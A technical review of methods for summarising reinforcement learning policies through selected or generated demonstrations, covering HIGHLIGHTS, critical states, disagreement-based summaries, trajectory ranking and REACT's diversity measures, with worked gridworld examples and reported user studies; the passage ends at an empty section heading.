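# Diverse demonstrations for interpreting reinforcement learning policies

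## Trained policies and demonstrations of their behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards actions that lead to more reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state of the environment. Such policies play video games, move robot arms and steer cars in simulators. People who rely on a policy can learn how it behaves by watching it, but it can meet far more situations than they have time to watch. Someone therefore has to choose which stretches of behaviour to show, and sometimes which situations to set up to produce behaviour worth showing. A demonstration is a stretch of behaviour that a person uses as evidence about the policy, and a summary is the limited set of demonstrations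 that the person sees.

### A grid with holes

The standard description of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. *REACT* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2024) defines it with six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward for each transition, a distribution μ over start states, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

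The gridworld that Altmann and colleagues use measures 11 by 11 cells. The outer ring is wall, which leaves 9 × 9 = 81 cells inside. The state is the agent's cell, and the actions are up, right, down and left. The reward is −1 for each step, +50 for reaching the target and −50 for stepping into a hole. The episode ends when the agent reaches the target or steps into a hole, or after 100 steps. *CROP* (Altmann, Ritz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of how policies cope with changed surroundings, uses the same rewards in a smaller grid.

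One run of a policy from a start state is a rollout. It yields a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards along the way. The return is the total reward on the trajectory, with discounting if γ is below 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

An agent that reaches the target in 14 steps has a return of 50 − 14 = 36. One that falls into a hole on its third step has a return of −3 − 50 = −53, and one that wanders until time runs out has −100. A three-step run to the target brings rewards of −1, −1 and +49, which add up to 47 without discounting and about 37.8 with γ = 0.9. Altmann and colleagues report undiscounted returns for the grid.

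The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Suppose the agent is four steps above the target, with a hole to its right and a wall to its left, and the policy would head straight down. Moving down is then worth 50 − 4 = 46. Moving left is worth 45, because the agent bumps into the wall and wastes a step. Moving up is worth 44, because the agent uses one step to go up and another to come back. Moving right, into the hole, is worth −1 − 50 = −51. The state value, V(s), is the expected return when the policy picks the action, here 46.

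### What a high return leaves open

One could write out a policy for 81 cells as a table and read it. Saulières (2026) explains in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that when the state space is too large for a table, or continuous, engineers approximate the policy or the values with a neural network, and the reasons for an action are then hidden in the network's weights. Even a small network is hard to interpret. The agents in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of toy environments for safety problems, used networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each. There are 10,000 weights between those two layers, and no single weight amounts to a rule such as "keep away from the hole".

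One can still query a policy by feeding it a state and recording the action it outputs. Altmann and colleagues did this for every cell of their small grid and drew a map of the results. There is no such map for a self-driving car, whose state includes speed, weather, road conditions, distances and the readings of several sensors. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) write in *Summarizing agent strategies* that it is typically infeasible to specify a system's behaviour in every such state.

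The usual substitute is one number, the average return. It equals the sum over start states of μ(s) × V(s), so it reflects only the starts to which μ gives weight. In the grid with holes, Altmann and colleagues trained a policy that always started from the same cell, so the average didn't include its performance from any other cell. From the training cell it reached the target in 14 steps, for a return of 36. From some other cells its return was slightly below −50, because it walked into a hole after a few steps. The researchers stopped training when the policy had only just begun to succeed, so the case doesn't show how often mature policies fail. It does show that a policy can earn a good return in training and still fail when it starts a few cells away.

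Averaging returns over many start cells helps, though less than one might hope. Suppose there are 80 possible start cells, and a policy has an average return of 40 from 72 of them but falls into a hole after two steps from the other eight. Its overall average is (72 × 40 − 8 × 52) / 80 = 30.8. A second policy that is slow from every cell but always reaches the goal, in 19 steps on average, scores 31. The averages are nearly equal even though only the first policy falls into holes, a difference that would matter to someone who wants to avoid them.

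*CROP* compares policies given the whole grid as input with policies given only a cropped view, such as the 5 by 5 cells around the agent. In training, all of them again started from one cell, in the top left corner, and both kinds passed a return of 40. Altmann and colleagues then moved the holes. The policies with the full view headed into the nearest hole, and reached the target only when they started in the cell next to the target. Those with the 5 by 5 view reached it by the shortest path from every cell. So a policy trained from a single start can still reach the target from other cells after the holes move, but the training return did not indicate which policies would.

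A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy meets in training and those it meets in use. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which inspired the grid with holes, warned that policies trained to maximise return may be brittle under slight changes, and tested this by moving a bridge over lava by one cell. More recent evidence comes from a richer environment, the driving simulator CARLA. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, reanalysed published CARLA results for seven training methods. The policies had learned on highways and then faced roundabouts, narrow roads and tunnels. Six of the seven methods lost more than 80 per cent of their training return, and the seventh lost 58 per cent. These figures are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read the training returns off published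 curves. The results also suggest that robustness to one shift is weak evidence of robustness to another. One method, SVEA, had a training return of about 90 and scored 98 under mild changes of weather and light, but 3.3 on the new roads.

### Choosing k trajectories

Saulières sorts more than 250 papers on explaining agents by whether a method explains a single action, a particular sequence of interactions, or the whole policy. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne illustrate the difference between the first and the last with a medical agent. An explanation of a single decision tells a doctor, after the fact, why the agent prescribed a certain drug to a certain patient. An account of the whole policy shows a range of patients and the treatment each would get, and a doctor can study it in advance. In the grid, an explanation of a single action would show why the agent turned left beside a hole, while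 an account of the policy would show which cells it gets home from. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines the two by adding explanations of single decisions to a summary of the policy.

Demonstrations are one route to an account of the whole policy. The simplest version is to play back recordings, and its faults are easy to see. A car may sit in traffic for an hour, and a viewer who gets bored may stop before anything telling happens. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, therefore posed the task as a problem of choice. Given recorded runs of an agent, choose a set

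T = ⟨t₁, …, tₖ⟩

in which each tᵢ is a trajectory of l consecutive states with the actions taken in them. The number k is the budget. It stands for the time and mental effort that the viewer can spare. They chose trajectories over single states because an isolated action means little without its context; one second of a car's driving reveals hardly anything. In their own experiment, with a Pac-Man game, k was 5 and l was 40, so a viewer saw at most 200 steps out of 50 simulated games.

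Amir and colleagues point out that one can either fix the budget k and look for the best summary of that size, or fix a guarantee, such as coverage of the state space, and look for the smallest summary that meets it. The second version suits a viewer who must not miss anything, but the resulting summary may be too long to watch.

Neither version defines what makes one set of k trajectories better than another, and trying every set is impractical even in the grid. Altmann and colleagues, with viewers' fatigue in mind, chose ten demonstrations per summary, and there are about 1.9 trillion ways to pick ten start cells out of 81. Methods therefore need a criterion for choosing a set, and they differ mainly in which one they use.

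### Selecting and generating

The methods also differ in where the candidate trajectories come from. Some select from existing rollouts, as HIGHLIGHTS does when it picks out moments where much reward is at stake. Selection takes little compute and shows only what the policy did, but it can't show behaviour missing from those rollouts. If the policy in the grid always takes its most probable action and always starts from the training cell, fifty rollouts will all be the same 14 steps, and no selection criterion will find the walk into the hole among them.

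The alternative is to generate new rollouts under conditions that someone has chosen. There are three places to intervene:

- The start state. Put the agent in another cell and let the policy run. REACT searches for start cells that bring out varied behaviour.
- The environment. Move the holes or the target, or change how the agent's moves work.
- The route. Override the policy for a few steps, walk the agent somewhere the policy would not have gone, and then hand back control. Since the agent got there by valid moves, the state is one that it can in fact reach.

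The distinction between the first two depends on what counts as the state. If the state is only the agent's position, moving a hole changes how the grid responds to actions. Wibowo and colleagues count a layout that stays fixed during an episode as part of the initial state, so by their definition moving a hole changes the start state. The choice of label matters mainly because a claim that a policy "copes with new start states" is much stronger under their definition.

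Generation needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state. It also makes far more demonstrations possible. A patient person could watch the policy from all 81 cells of the grid. For a robot arm, Altmann and colleagues described the start by six numbers of nine bits each, three for the gripper's position and three for the target's, which makes 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion, possible starts. A generated demonstration shows what the policy does from a given cell but not how often the agent will be in that cell, so the viewer needs that information from another source.

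### What the viewer is trying to do

People watch demonstrations for different reasons. Some want to predict the agent's actions, such as which way it will turn in a given cell. Others want to predict whether it will succeed from a given start, for example to decide whether to leave it unsupervised. Still others need to choose between two policies or find failures. Amir and colleagues propose measuring a summary by how well people perform such tasks, and they expect different tasks to call for different summaries.

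The invented policy that fails from eight of its 80 start cells illustrates the conflict. A summary of five start cells picked at random has about a 58 per cent chance of including none of the eight, so it is more likely than not to be useless to the tester. A summary of five failing starts is very good for finding failures but very bad for predicting success, since a viewer who takes it as typical will conclude that the policy always fails, when it succeeds from nine starts in ten. Criteria based on what is at stake favour summaries of this second kind. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier survey with the same title as Saulières's, observes that such criteria tend to highlight extreme behaviour, in states where the agent risks doing very badly.

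A buyer choosing between agents also needs to see where they behave differently. Suppose a second policy matches the first everywhere except from those eight cells, where it avoids the holes. The buyer then needs to see only those eight cells. Most methods summarise each agent separately, which can describe each one well but compare them poorly. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two such summaries may show regions where the agents act alike, even when their overall ability differs greatly.

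Predicting the agent's actions depends as much on the viewer as on the footage, because the viewer has to extrapolate from a few trajectories to cells that none of them crosses. One viewer may copy the pattern of moves, while another may infer the agent's goal and reason from it. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) simulated both habits and found that a policy was easier to reconstruct from a summary built for the same habit used to reconstruct it. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, object that demonstrations leave too much to the viewer's interpretation, and have a language model describe the patterns in words. The objection is fair, but a written description also has to rest on observed behaviour, and a model that has seen only the 14 steps from the training cell has no more evidence about the holes than a person who has watched the same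 steps.

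## Selecting moments where reward is at stake

Most steps in a recorded game matter little, because the agent would do about as well whichever action it took. HIGHLIGHTS, the method of Amir and Amir for choosing among recorded runs, looks for the exceptions. It scores each state by its importance, the gap between the values of the best and the worst action there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

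The measure comes from research on agents that coach other agents but can give only limited advice, so the coach has to save it for the moments that matter.

The cell in the earlier example is four steps above the target, with a hole to its right and a wall to its left. Moving down is worth 46 and moving right is worth −51, so the importance is 46 − (−51) = 97. If the agent is instead in open space four steps above the target, moving down is still worth 46, but each of the other moves adds two steps and is worth 44, so the importance is 2. If the policy always takes the shortest safe path, a cell beside a hole and d steps from the target has an importance of (50 − d) + 51 = 101 − d. Cells beside holes therefore score far above the rest, and those nearest the target score highest because the best move there is worth the most.

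### How HIGHLIGHTS fills a summary

HIGHLIGHTS watches the agent play 50 simulated games and fills five places in the summary as it goes:

1. After each step, it adds the state and action to a running record of the last 40.
2. It computes I(s) for the current state.
3. If the summary has a free place, the state takes it. If not, the state must have a higher importance than the lowest in the summary, whose clip then drops out.
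4. Ten steps later, it saves the running record as the clip for that state. The clip holds 29 states before the important one, the state itself and the ten that follow.
5. It considers no new state until 50 steps after the last one it chose, so that clips don't overlap.

The procedure keeps only five clips and one running record in memory, so it can run while the agent is still training. However, because it makes a single pass, it can miss more important states. If a state with an importance of 60 takes a place and one with 97 follows 20 steps later, the waiting rule excludes the second state, and the clip of the first has already ended. A moment like the second can then be selected only if a similar one occurs in another game.

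The most important states may also resemble each other, in which case five clips show little more than one. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant by the same researchers, changes the comparison in step 3. Suppose a summary has room for two states and already contains two cells, each beside a different hole. One cell is four steps from the target and has an importance of 97. The other is on the far side of the grid, ten steps from the target, and has an importance of 91. The agent then reaches another cell beside the first hole, with an importance of 96. HIGHLIGHTS compares 96 with the lowest importance in the summary, 91, and replaces the far cell, so the viewer sees the same hole twice. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares 96 with the importance of the most similar state in the summary, which is the cell beside the same hole, at 97. Because 96 is lower, it leaves out the new state and keeps the far cell.

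A state of modest importance can stay in the summary until a similar but more important state replaces it. The trade-off is that the summary may omit states that rank near the top in importance. The variant also needs a measure of similarity, and Amir and Amir suggest the straight-line distance between lists of numbers describing the two states.

### The Pac-Man experiments

Amir and Amir tested both versions in a Pac-Man game, where a pellet is worth 10 points and a power pellet 50. A power pellet also lets Pac-Man eat ghosts for a short time, at 200 points each. The researchers trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, and these averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the scores hidden, and picked the agent they would want to play for them. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

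The first experiment had 40 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each compared all three pairs of agents using three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, random clips, and the first clips of the recording, which show what a viewer would see by watching from the start until time ran out. Amir and Amir report the gains as odds ratios. The odds, meaning the number of correct choices divided by the number of wrong ones, were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. If half the choices were correct with the weaker summary, about 92 and 70 per cent would be correct with HIGHLIGHTS.

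The advantage over random clips came mainly from the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes, the only pair for which it was statistically significant. The 200- and 400-episode agents played too much alike for any summary to help much, while the 200- and 2,000-episode agents differed so much that random clips were enough. The first clips misled people about that last pair, apparently because the best agent took more risks early in the game and viewers mistook this for poor play.

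Participants also compared the helpfulness of two summaries of the same agent, on a scale where 7 favoured HIGHLIGHTS and 4 was neutral. The median rating was 6 against the first clips and 5 against random clips, but the preference was significant only for the best agent, whose medians were 7 and 6. Amir and Amir suggest that the best agent had more skills to show, such as escaping ghosts and then eating a power pellet to attack them. They add that the less trained agents' value estimates may have been too poor to pick out the important states.

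Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. On the pair of agents where HIGHLIGHTS clearly led to more accurate choices than random clips, participants felt no more confident in those choices. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary can't tell what it has left out.

A second experiment, with 48 new participants, replaced the first clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Both versions of the algorithm beat random clips across all the pairs, with odds ratios of 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest pair, the 200- and 400-episode agents, where the odds ratio was 4.2. Participants often explained their choice by pointing to a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent. Everyone appears to have seen the same diverse summary of each agent, so this result depends on a few clips, and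 another run of the algorithm might have left out that one. Participants leaned towards the diverse summary for the 400-episode agent, though not significantly, and had no preference between summaries of the best agent.

### Critical states and the decision to take over

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted to help people decide whether to use a robot and, once it is running, when to take control from it. They call a state critical if the robot has to take one of a few particular actions there, and they give two tests. The first uses values. A state is critical if

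max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

for some threshold t. The left side is the cost of picking an action at random instead of the best one. Beside the hole, the average value is (46 + 45 + 44 − 51) / 4 = 21, so the gap is 25. In open space the average is 44.5 and the gap is 1.5.

The second test uses only the policy's action probabilities, so methods that leave reward out of the selection can use it. A state is critical under this test if the entropy of those probabilities, −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s), is below a threshold. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its choices across actions and low when it nearly always picks the same one. For example, it is 1.39 when four moves have a probability of 25 per cent each, and 0.17 when one move has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each.

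Entropy is informative only if the policy acts randomly where the choice doesn't matter. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this, and a policy that is nearly certain everywhere would make every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that also rewards random behaviour, so that the policy commits to an action only where this raises the return. Even then, they found the value test more reliable, because a policy can earn the reward for randomness by exploiting quirks of the simulator.

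To build a summary, they recorded 10,000 steps and kept the 1,000 most critical states. They sorted these into ten groups by how similar the activity was in the last hidden layer of the policy's network, and showed the viewer the most critical state of each group. The grouping serves the same purpose as the comparison in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

The viewer then compares the robot's critical states with the states they consider critical. A car that doesn't treat a red light as critical hasn't learned something basic about driving. Treating slowing down as critical on a clear road also shows that the car has learned the task wrongly, but this error is less dangerous. A user who accepts the policy anyway should later take over in states that they consider critical but the policy doesn't treat as critical.

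Huang and colleagues first tested how people respond to such errors by showing 72 participants hand-made sets of states from Pong. Trust fell sharply when the paddle made the wrong move. It did not fall significantly when a critical state was missing or superfluous, though participants tended to take over somewhat more often. Participants who had seen the correct moves were still too cautious, and almost half would have taken over in a critical state much like the ones they had watched the policy handle.

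The main study used two policies for a highway simulator and 60 participants. The better policy, trained for 10,000 iterations, crashed about once every 700 steps, and the worse one, trained for 3,000, crashed about once every 640. Despite the similar crash rates, the worse policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Participants saw ten critical states from each policy, a one-minute drive by each, or each policy's behaviour in random states. They then rated how likely they were to take control in a series of test situations.

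Only people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). They also rated the worse policy as less trustworthy, but that difference was not significant. They were less inclined than the other groups to take over from either policy. Huang and colleagues count this as a gain in trust, but it is doubtful that trusting the worse policy more is an improvement, since extra trust helps only in situations that the policy can handle.

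They leave open what to do about a policy that performs well but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect that such a policy will fail outside its training distribution. Frost and colleagues later compared critical states with demonstrations from outside that distribution.

### Worst, average or second-best action

Ms. Pac-Man has at most four moves in the version that Amir and Amir used, but nine in the version for the Atari 2600 console. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to agents with neural networks in the Atari version and found that the original formula no longer worked well. Some of the nine actions overlap. In many positions "left" and "up-left" have the same effect, so an agent may settle on one and hardly ever try the other. Two of the three agents clearly avoided certain actions. Training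 had then done little to correct the values of those actions, and an arbitrarily low value for a neglected action can make any state look important. Huber and colleagues replaced the worst action with the second-best:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

The choice of formula changes which grid cells a viewer would see. The table lists the scores for three cells, each four steps above the target.

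| Cell | Values of the four moves | Best − worst | Best − average | Best − second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 46, 44, 44, 44 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| One hole and a wall beside it | 46, 45, 44, −51 | 97 | 25 | 1 |
| Holes on three sides | 46, −51, −51, −51 | 97 | 72.75 | 97 |

The original formula gives the same score to a cell with one fatal move and a cell with three. The second-best formula identifies the cell with a single safe move, but it ranks the cell beside one hole below open space, because bumping into the wall is nearly as good as moving down. It is also sensitive to overlapping actions. If the agent had a fifth action that also moved it down, the two best values would be equal and the gap would be zero in all three cells. The average works best in this small example, although a neglected action with an unrealistically low value would distort it too.

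Amir and Amir anticipated this kind of problem. They warned that when an agent has many actions, the worst may be one it would never consider, and they proposed the variance of the values as a possible replacement.

The second-best formula still did well with viewers. Huber and colleagues trained three agents with different rewards: the ordinary game score, power pellets only, and the game score with an extra penalty for getting caught. From 10,000 recorded steps per agent, they picked states in order of importance, skipping any that looked too similar to one already chosen. Working from a finished recording also keeps an early state from blocking a better one. They divided 133 participants into four groups, who saw either important states or randomly drawn ones, with or without heat maps of the parts of the screen that influenced the agent's decision.

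The groups that saw important states were better at picking the stronger agent and describing each agent's goals, and they were more satisfied with the videos. The heat maps made little difference in most cases, so *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* tried a different way of explaining single decisions instead.

In their preprint, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) called the control group's videos "random summaries", but in the published article they call them "likelihood-based". The second name is more accurate because a uniform draw from recorded play favours the states the agent visits most, so the control group saw typical play. The study therefore shows that viewers learned more about an agent's skill and aims from high-stakes moments than from typical ones. It did not test whether viewers could judge how often the agent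 gets into high-stakes moments.

### When the agent's values are wrong

All these gaps depend on the agent's own value estimates. Suppose that after training, the agent mistakenly estimates that moving right, into the hole, is worth 47, and correctly estimates the other moves at 46, 45 and 44. The agent will walk into the hole, but the cell's computed importance is only 47 − 44 = 3, so HIGHLIGHTS is likely to leave out the fatal step. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate makes mistakes only where its estimates are wrong, so the states a tester most wants to see are among those where the importance score is least reliable.

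Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may fail to identify states that people would consider important. They suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, so that an agent whose estimates account for the hole could draw attention to the cell. Huang and colleagues rely on the viewer to notice that an expected critical state is missing. They admit that this is difficult, and the weak response to missing states in their Pong study supports this.

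Besides correcting the scores, a second agent can help select states. Amitai and Amir, in *I Don't Think So*, choose those in which the two agents would act differently. One agent, the Leader, plays the game while the algorithm checks which action the other, the Disagreer, would take in each state. Where the actions differ, the simulator runs the Disagreer for a few steps, records the result, and returns to that state so that the Leader can continue. The agents then swap roles, because the Leader determines which parts of the game they reach.

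This produces far too many disagreements to show, so the algorithm ranks them by the states they lead to. It rescales each agent's values to between 0 and 1 and adds the two agents' values for the last state on each branch. The importance of the disagreement is the difference between the two sums. If the Leader's branch ends in a state that the agents value at 0.9 and 0.8, and the Disagreer's ends in one they value at 0.3 and 0.5, the importance is 1.7 − 0.8 = 0.9. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, and both end up in the same position, the importance is zero, however poorly each agent rates the other's choice.

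The clearest evidence for the method comes from Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. Amitai and Amir trained an expert agent with an average score of 110,000 and two weaker ones with 55,000 and 50,000, and asked 74 people to pick the better player in each pair. People who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries did poorly, even though the expert scored twice as much as the others. Many of them thought the expert was indecisive, probably because of a single clip in which the frog hopped back and forth between logs. Those who saw disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs.

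In a second study, 45 people judged which of two highway drivers had a stronger tendency, such as driving fast or keeping its distance. Summaries of disagreements did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS summaries in only one comparison, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one driver happened to show it only in the bottom lane. Most participants found the two methods equally helpful.

A summary of disagreements can't show a mistake that both agents make, because they choose the same action. It also needs a clear way to decide when two actions differ. Two cars that steer on a continuous scale will almost never choose exactly the same angle, so nearly every state would count as a disagreement. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) notes that earlier summary methods depend on a discrete set of actions and proposes measuring how far two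 agents' behaviour diverges instead.

### Ranking whole trajectories

Amir and Amir also suggested scoring whole trajectories instead of single states. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) do this by multiplying each state's gap in value between the best and worst actions by a second factor, then averaging the products over the trajectory. They tried several factors and preferred the value of the current state divided by the value of the goal state, which rises as the agent approaches its goal.

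The runs used to test the ranking came from throughout training and included both good and bad ones. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the five top-ranked runs had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. The top five by the gap alone had an average reward of 117, and all reached the limit of 1,000 steps. A simpler factor, which measures how much the value of the chosen action exceeds that of the average action, gave an average reward of 188. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed arm, the preferred factor shortened the top runs only from 70 steps to 68.8.

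Clifford and colleagues then took the best run under each ranking and, at every step, forced the agent to take a different action before letting it continue as usual. All the alternatives to the run chosen with the goal factor earned less reward in LunarLander and took longer in Acrobot, but some alternatives to the run chosen by the gap alone were better than the original. This kind of comparison is a direct answer to a viewer who asks why the agent didn't do something else.

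The grid suggests why averaging the gaps can rank a failed run above a successful one. An early version of the agent might keep bumping into the wall beside the hole until time runs out. It would spend 100 steps in a cell with an importance of 97, so its average would be 97 and its return −100. A successful 14-step run that passes two such cells and otherwise crosses open space would average about 15. The goal factor doesn't correct the ranking, because the cell is only four steps from the target and its value is already high. This problem is evidently less severe in LunarLander, but the result there may not carry over to other tasks.

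Clifford and colleagues judge a ranking by whether it finds successful runs, without testing it on viewers. A summary of the best runs can explain what the agent does when things go well, but someone looking for failures would learn more from the runs it leaves out. They report that the method is less useful for a fully trained agent, whose runs are nearly all of the same quality, and suggest looking for the few critical states within a single run instead.

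### States that never come up

An importance score, like any other way of selecting from recordings, can't make up for runs that are all alike. Atari Pac-Man is deterministic, so Huber and colleagues made the agent wait a random number of steps, up to 30, at the start of each game. The wait varies the play, but the agent still chooses its own route afterward.

Simulating games at random is an inefficient way to find rare situations. If a situation arises in one game out of 1,000, fifty simulated games have about a 5 per cent chance of including it, and a tester would need about 3,000 games to raise that to 95 per cent. Amir and Amir propose letting viewers explore the agent's behaviour in other states, but viewers would still have to decide which states to try.

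## What makes a set of demonstrations diverse

A new start state is useful only if the resulting run shows the viewer something that earlier runs did not. Two runs to the target from neighbouring cells are nearly the same demonstration, whereas a run that ends in a hole adds something new. To search for diverse runs automatically, a method has to score how much each run differs from the others. The score depends on whether the method compares where the agent goes, which actions it takes, its confidence in them, or how the run ends.

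### Varied runs and varied policies

Much of the research on diverse behaviour in reinforcement learning aims instead to train several policies that solve one task in different ways. Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, give the example of a doctor who can prescribe several small doses of a drug or a single large one. Both treatments may work equally well on average, but a forgetful patient will do better with the single dose, so the doctor benefits from knowing both.

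They train the first policy in the usual way. Each later policy then maximises

J = expected return + α × (MMD² to the most similar earlier policy)

where α sets how much being different counts against doing well. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, is a distance between two probability distributions, in this case the distributions of trajectories that two policies produce:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)]

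Here x and x′ are independent trajectories from one policy, y and y′ are independent trajectories from the other, and k measures how similar two trajectories are. Suppose k is 1 for trajectories that end at the same goal and 0 otherwise. If the first policy always goes to the left goal and the second always goes to the right one, MMD² is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. If the second policy instead goes left half the time and right half the time, MMD² is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5.

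Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, require every new policy to earn at least a set share of the best policy's average reward, say 90 per cent. Each policy that meets this requirement should also differ as much as possible from the earlier ones in its successor features, which are long-run averages of chosen features of the states it visits and the actions it takes. The resulting policies moved simulated bodies in visibly different ways.

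These methods create new behaviour by changing the policy. A summary must keep the policy unchanged, so it can show only the variety the policy already has. A robot's owner cannot learn from ten good walking policies what the one installed in the robot will do on a slope. The 90 per cent rule makes sense for someone choosing among good alternatives, but in a summary it would exclude the failures that a tester is looking for.

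MMD also compares whole distributions rather than the single trajectories that make up a summary. The distance from a policy to itself is therefore zero, even if the policy acts partly at random and no two of its runs are alike. A viewer needs to see the differences between those runs.

### Three measures of a trajectory

REACT scores trajectories with three measures, none of which uses the reward. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, define them in a longer version of their original study. Local diversity is the share of all possible positions that one trajectory visits:

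D_l(τ) = distinct positions in τ / all positions

In the grid of 81 cells, a direct path over five cells has a local diversity of 5/81 ≈ 0.06, while a run that wanders over 40 cells scores 0.49. Altmann and colleagues argue that a winding path is more informative than a direct one, even if it earns less reward, because it shows the policy in more situations. They also delete consecutive repeats of a state before comparing trajectories, so an agent that bumps into a wall until time runs out has a trajectory of one cell and a local diversity of 0.01.

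Global diversity is the distance from a trajectory to its nearest neighbour in the set. It builds on the distance from a single position s to a trajectory τ, written d(s, τ), which is the straight-line distance from s to the closest position in τ. The distance between two trajectories averages this over the positions in both:

δ(τ, τ′) = [Σ d(s, τ′) + Σ d(s′, τ)] / (|τ| + |τ′|)

The first sum runs over the positions s in τ and the second over the positions s′ in τ′, while |τ| is the number of positions in τ. Global diversity is then

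D_g(τ, T) = smallest δ(τ, τ′) in T / largest distance between two positions

where T is the set of other trajectories. The largest distance in the grid is from corner to corner, √(8² + 8²) ≈ 11.3 cells.

Measuring in both directions matters when one path lies inside another. Suppose one run covers the first five cells of a row and another covers all nine. Every cell of the short run is also in the long one, so the distance from the short run to the long one is zero. But the last four cells of the long run are 1, 2, 3 and 4 cells away from the short one, so measuring in both directions gives a δ of 10/14 ≈ 0.71, and the long run doesn't count as a copy.

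A candidate's distance to its nearest neighbour in the set is also a better measure than its average distance to the set. Suppose the set already contains a path along the top row and one along the bottom row, eight rows apart. A second copy of the top path has distances of 0 and 8, and a path along the middle row has distances of 4 and 4. The average is 4 for both, but the smallest distance is 0 for the copy and 4 for the middle path, so the nearest-neighbour measure ranks the middle path higher, as a viewer would want.

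Action certainty is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took:

C(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ π(a | s)

Averaging certainty over a run can hide a single uncertain step. If the policy gives its action a probability of 0.98 on 13 steps and 0.30 on the one step beside a hole, the run's certainty is 0.93. A run with a probability of 0.93 at every step gets the same score, even though the uncertain step in the first run may be the one worth watching. For a robot arm with continuous forces, π(a | s) is a probability density, which can exceed 1, so the measure needs rescaling to fit a range from 0 to 1.

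### The joint fitness

REACT combines the three measures into one score, the joint fitness:

F(τ, T) = D_g(τ, T) + min √[(D_l(τ) − D_l(t))² + (C(τ) − C(t))²]

where the minimum is over the trajectories t in T. The square root is the distance between two trajectories when one plots each as a point, with local diversity on one axis and certainty on the other. An exact copy of a trajectory in the set has a fitness of zero.

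Take two straight paths of five cells each, one along row 2 and one along row 5, over the same columns. The policy's certainty is 0.9 on one and 0.6 on the other. Each cell is three cells from the nearest cell of the other path, so

- the trajectory distance is (5 × 3 + 5 × 3) / 10 = 3,
- the global diversity is 3 / 11.3 ≈ 0.27,
- the local diversity is 5/81 ≈ 0.06 for both, a difference of 0,
- the difference in certainty is 0.3, and
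- the joint fitness is 0.27 + √(0² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.57.

Certainty contributes slightly more than half of the score, and local diversity contributes nothing. If the second path crossed 14 cells instead of five and its distance stayed the same, the square root would rise only from 0.30 to 0.32. For local diversity alone to add 0.3, one path would have to visit 24 more cells than the other, but the longest direct route in the grid, from corner to corner, has only 17 cells.

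Altmann and colleagues add the terms without weights because each is scaled from 0 to 1, and they report that preliminary studies supported this. But terms with the same range need not vary by the same amount. When a policy heads fairly directly for its target, local diversity stays near the bottom of its range, while certainty can vary over most of its range. Equal weighting therefore treats a gap of 0.09 in certainty as equivalent to one row of distance, or about seven extra cells.

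The formula also takes its two minimums separately, so they can come from different neighbours. Suppose the set contains run A, on which the policy's certainty is 0.5, and run B, six rows away, with a certainty of 0.9. A new run passes between them, one row from A and five from B, with a certainty of 0.9, and visits as many cells as B. Its nearest neighbour in space is A, which gives a global diversity of 0.09. Its nearest neighbour in the other two measures is B, which gives zero. The joint fitness is 0.09, so the new run looks redundant, even though it shows something A and B don't: the policy acting confidently right next to a place where it was less certain. If A and B also visit equally many cells, comparing the new run with one neighbour at a time would give 0.49 for A and 0.44 for B.

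### High and low certainty

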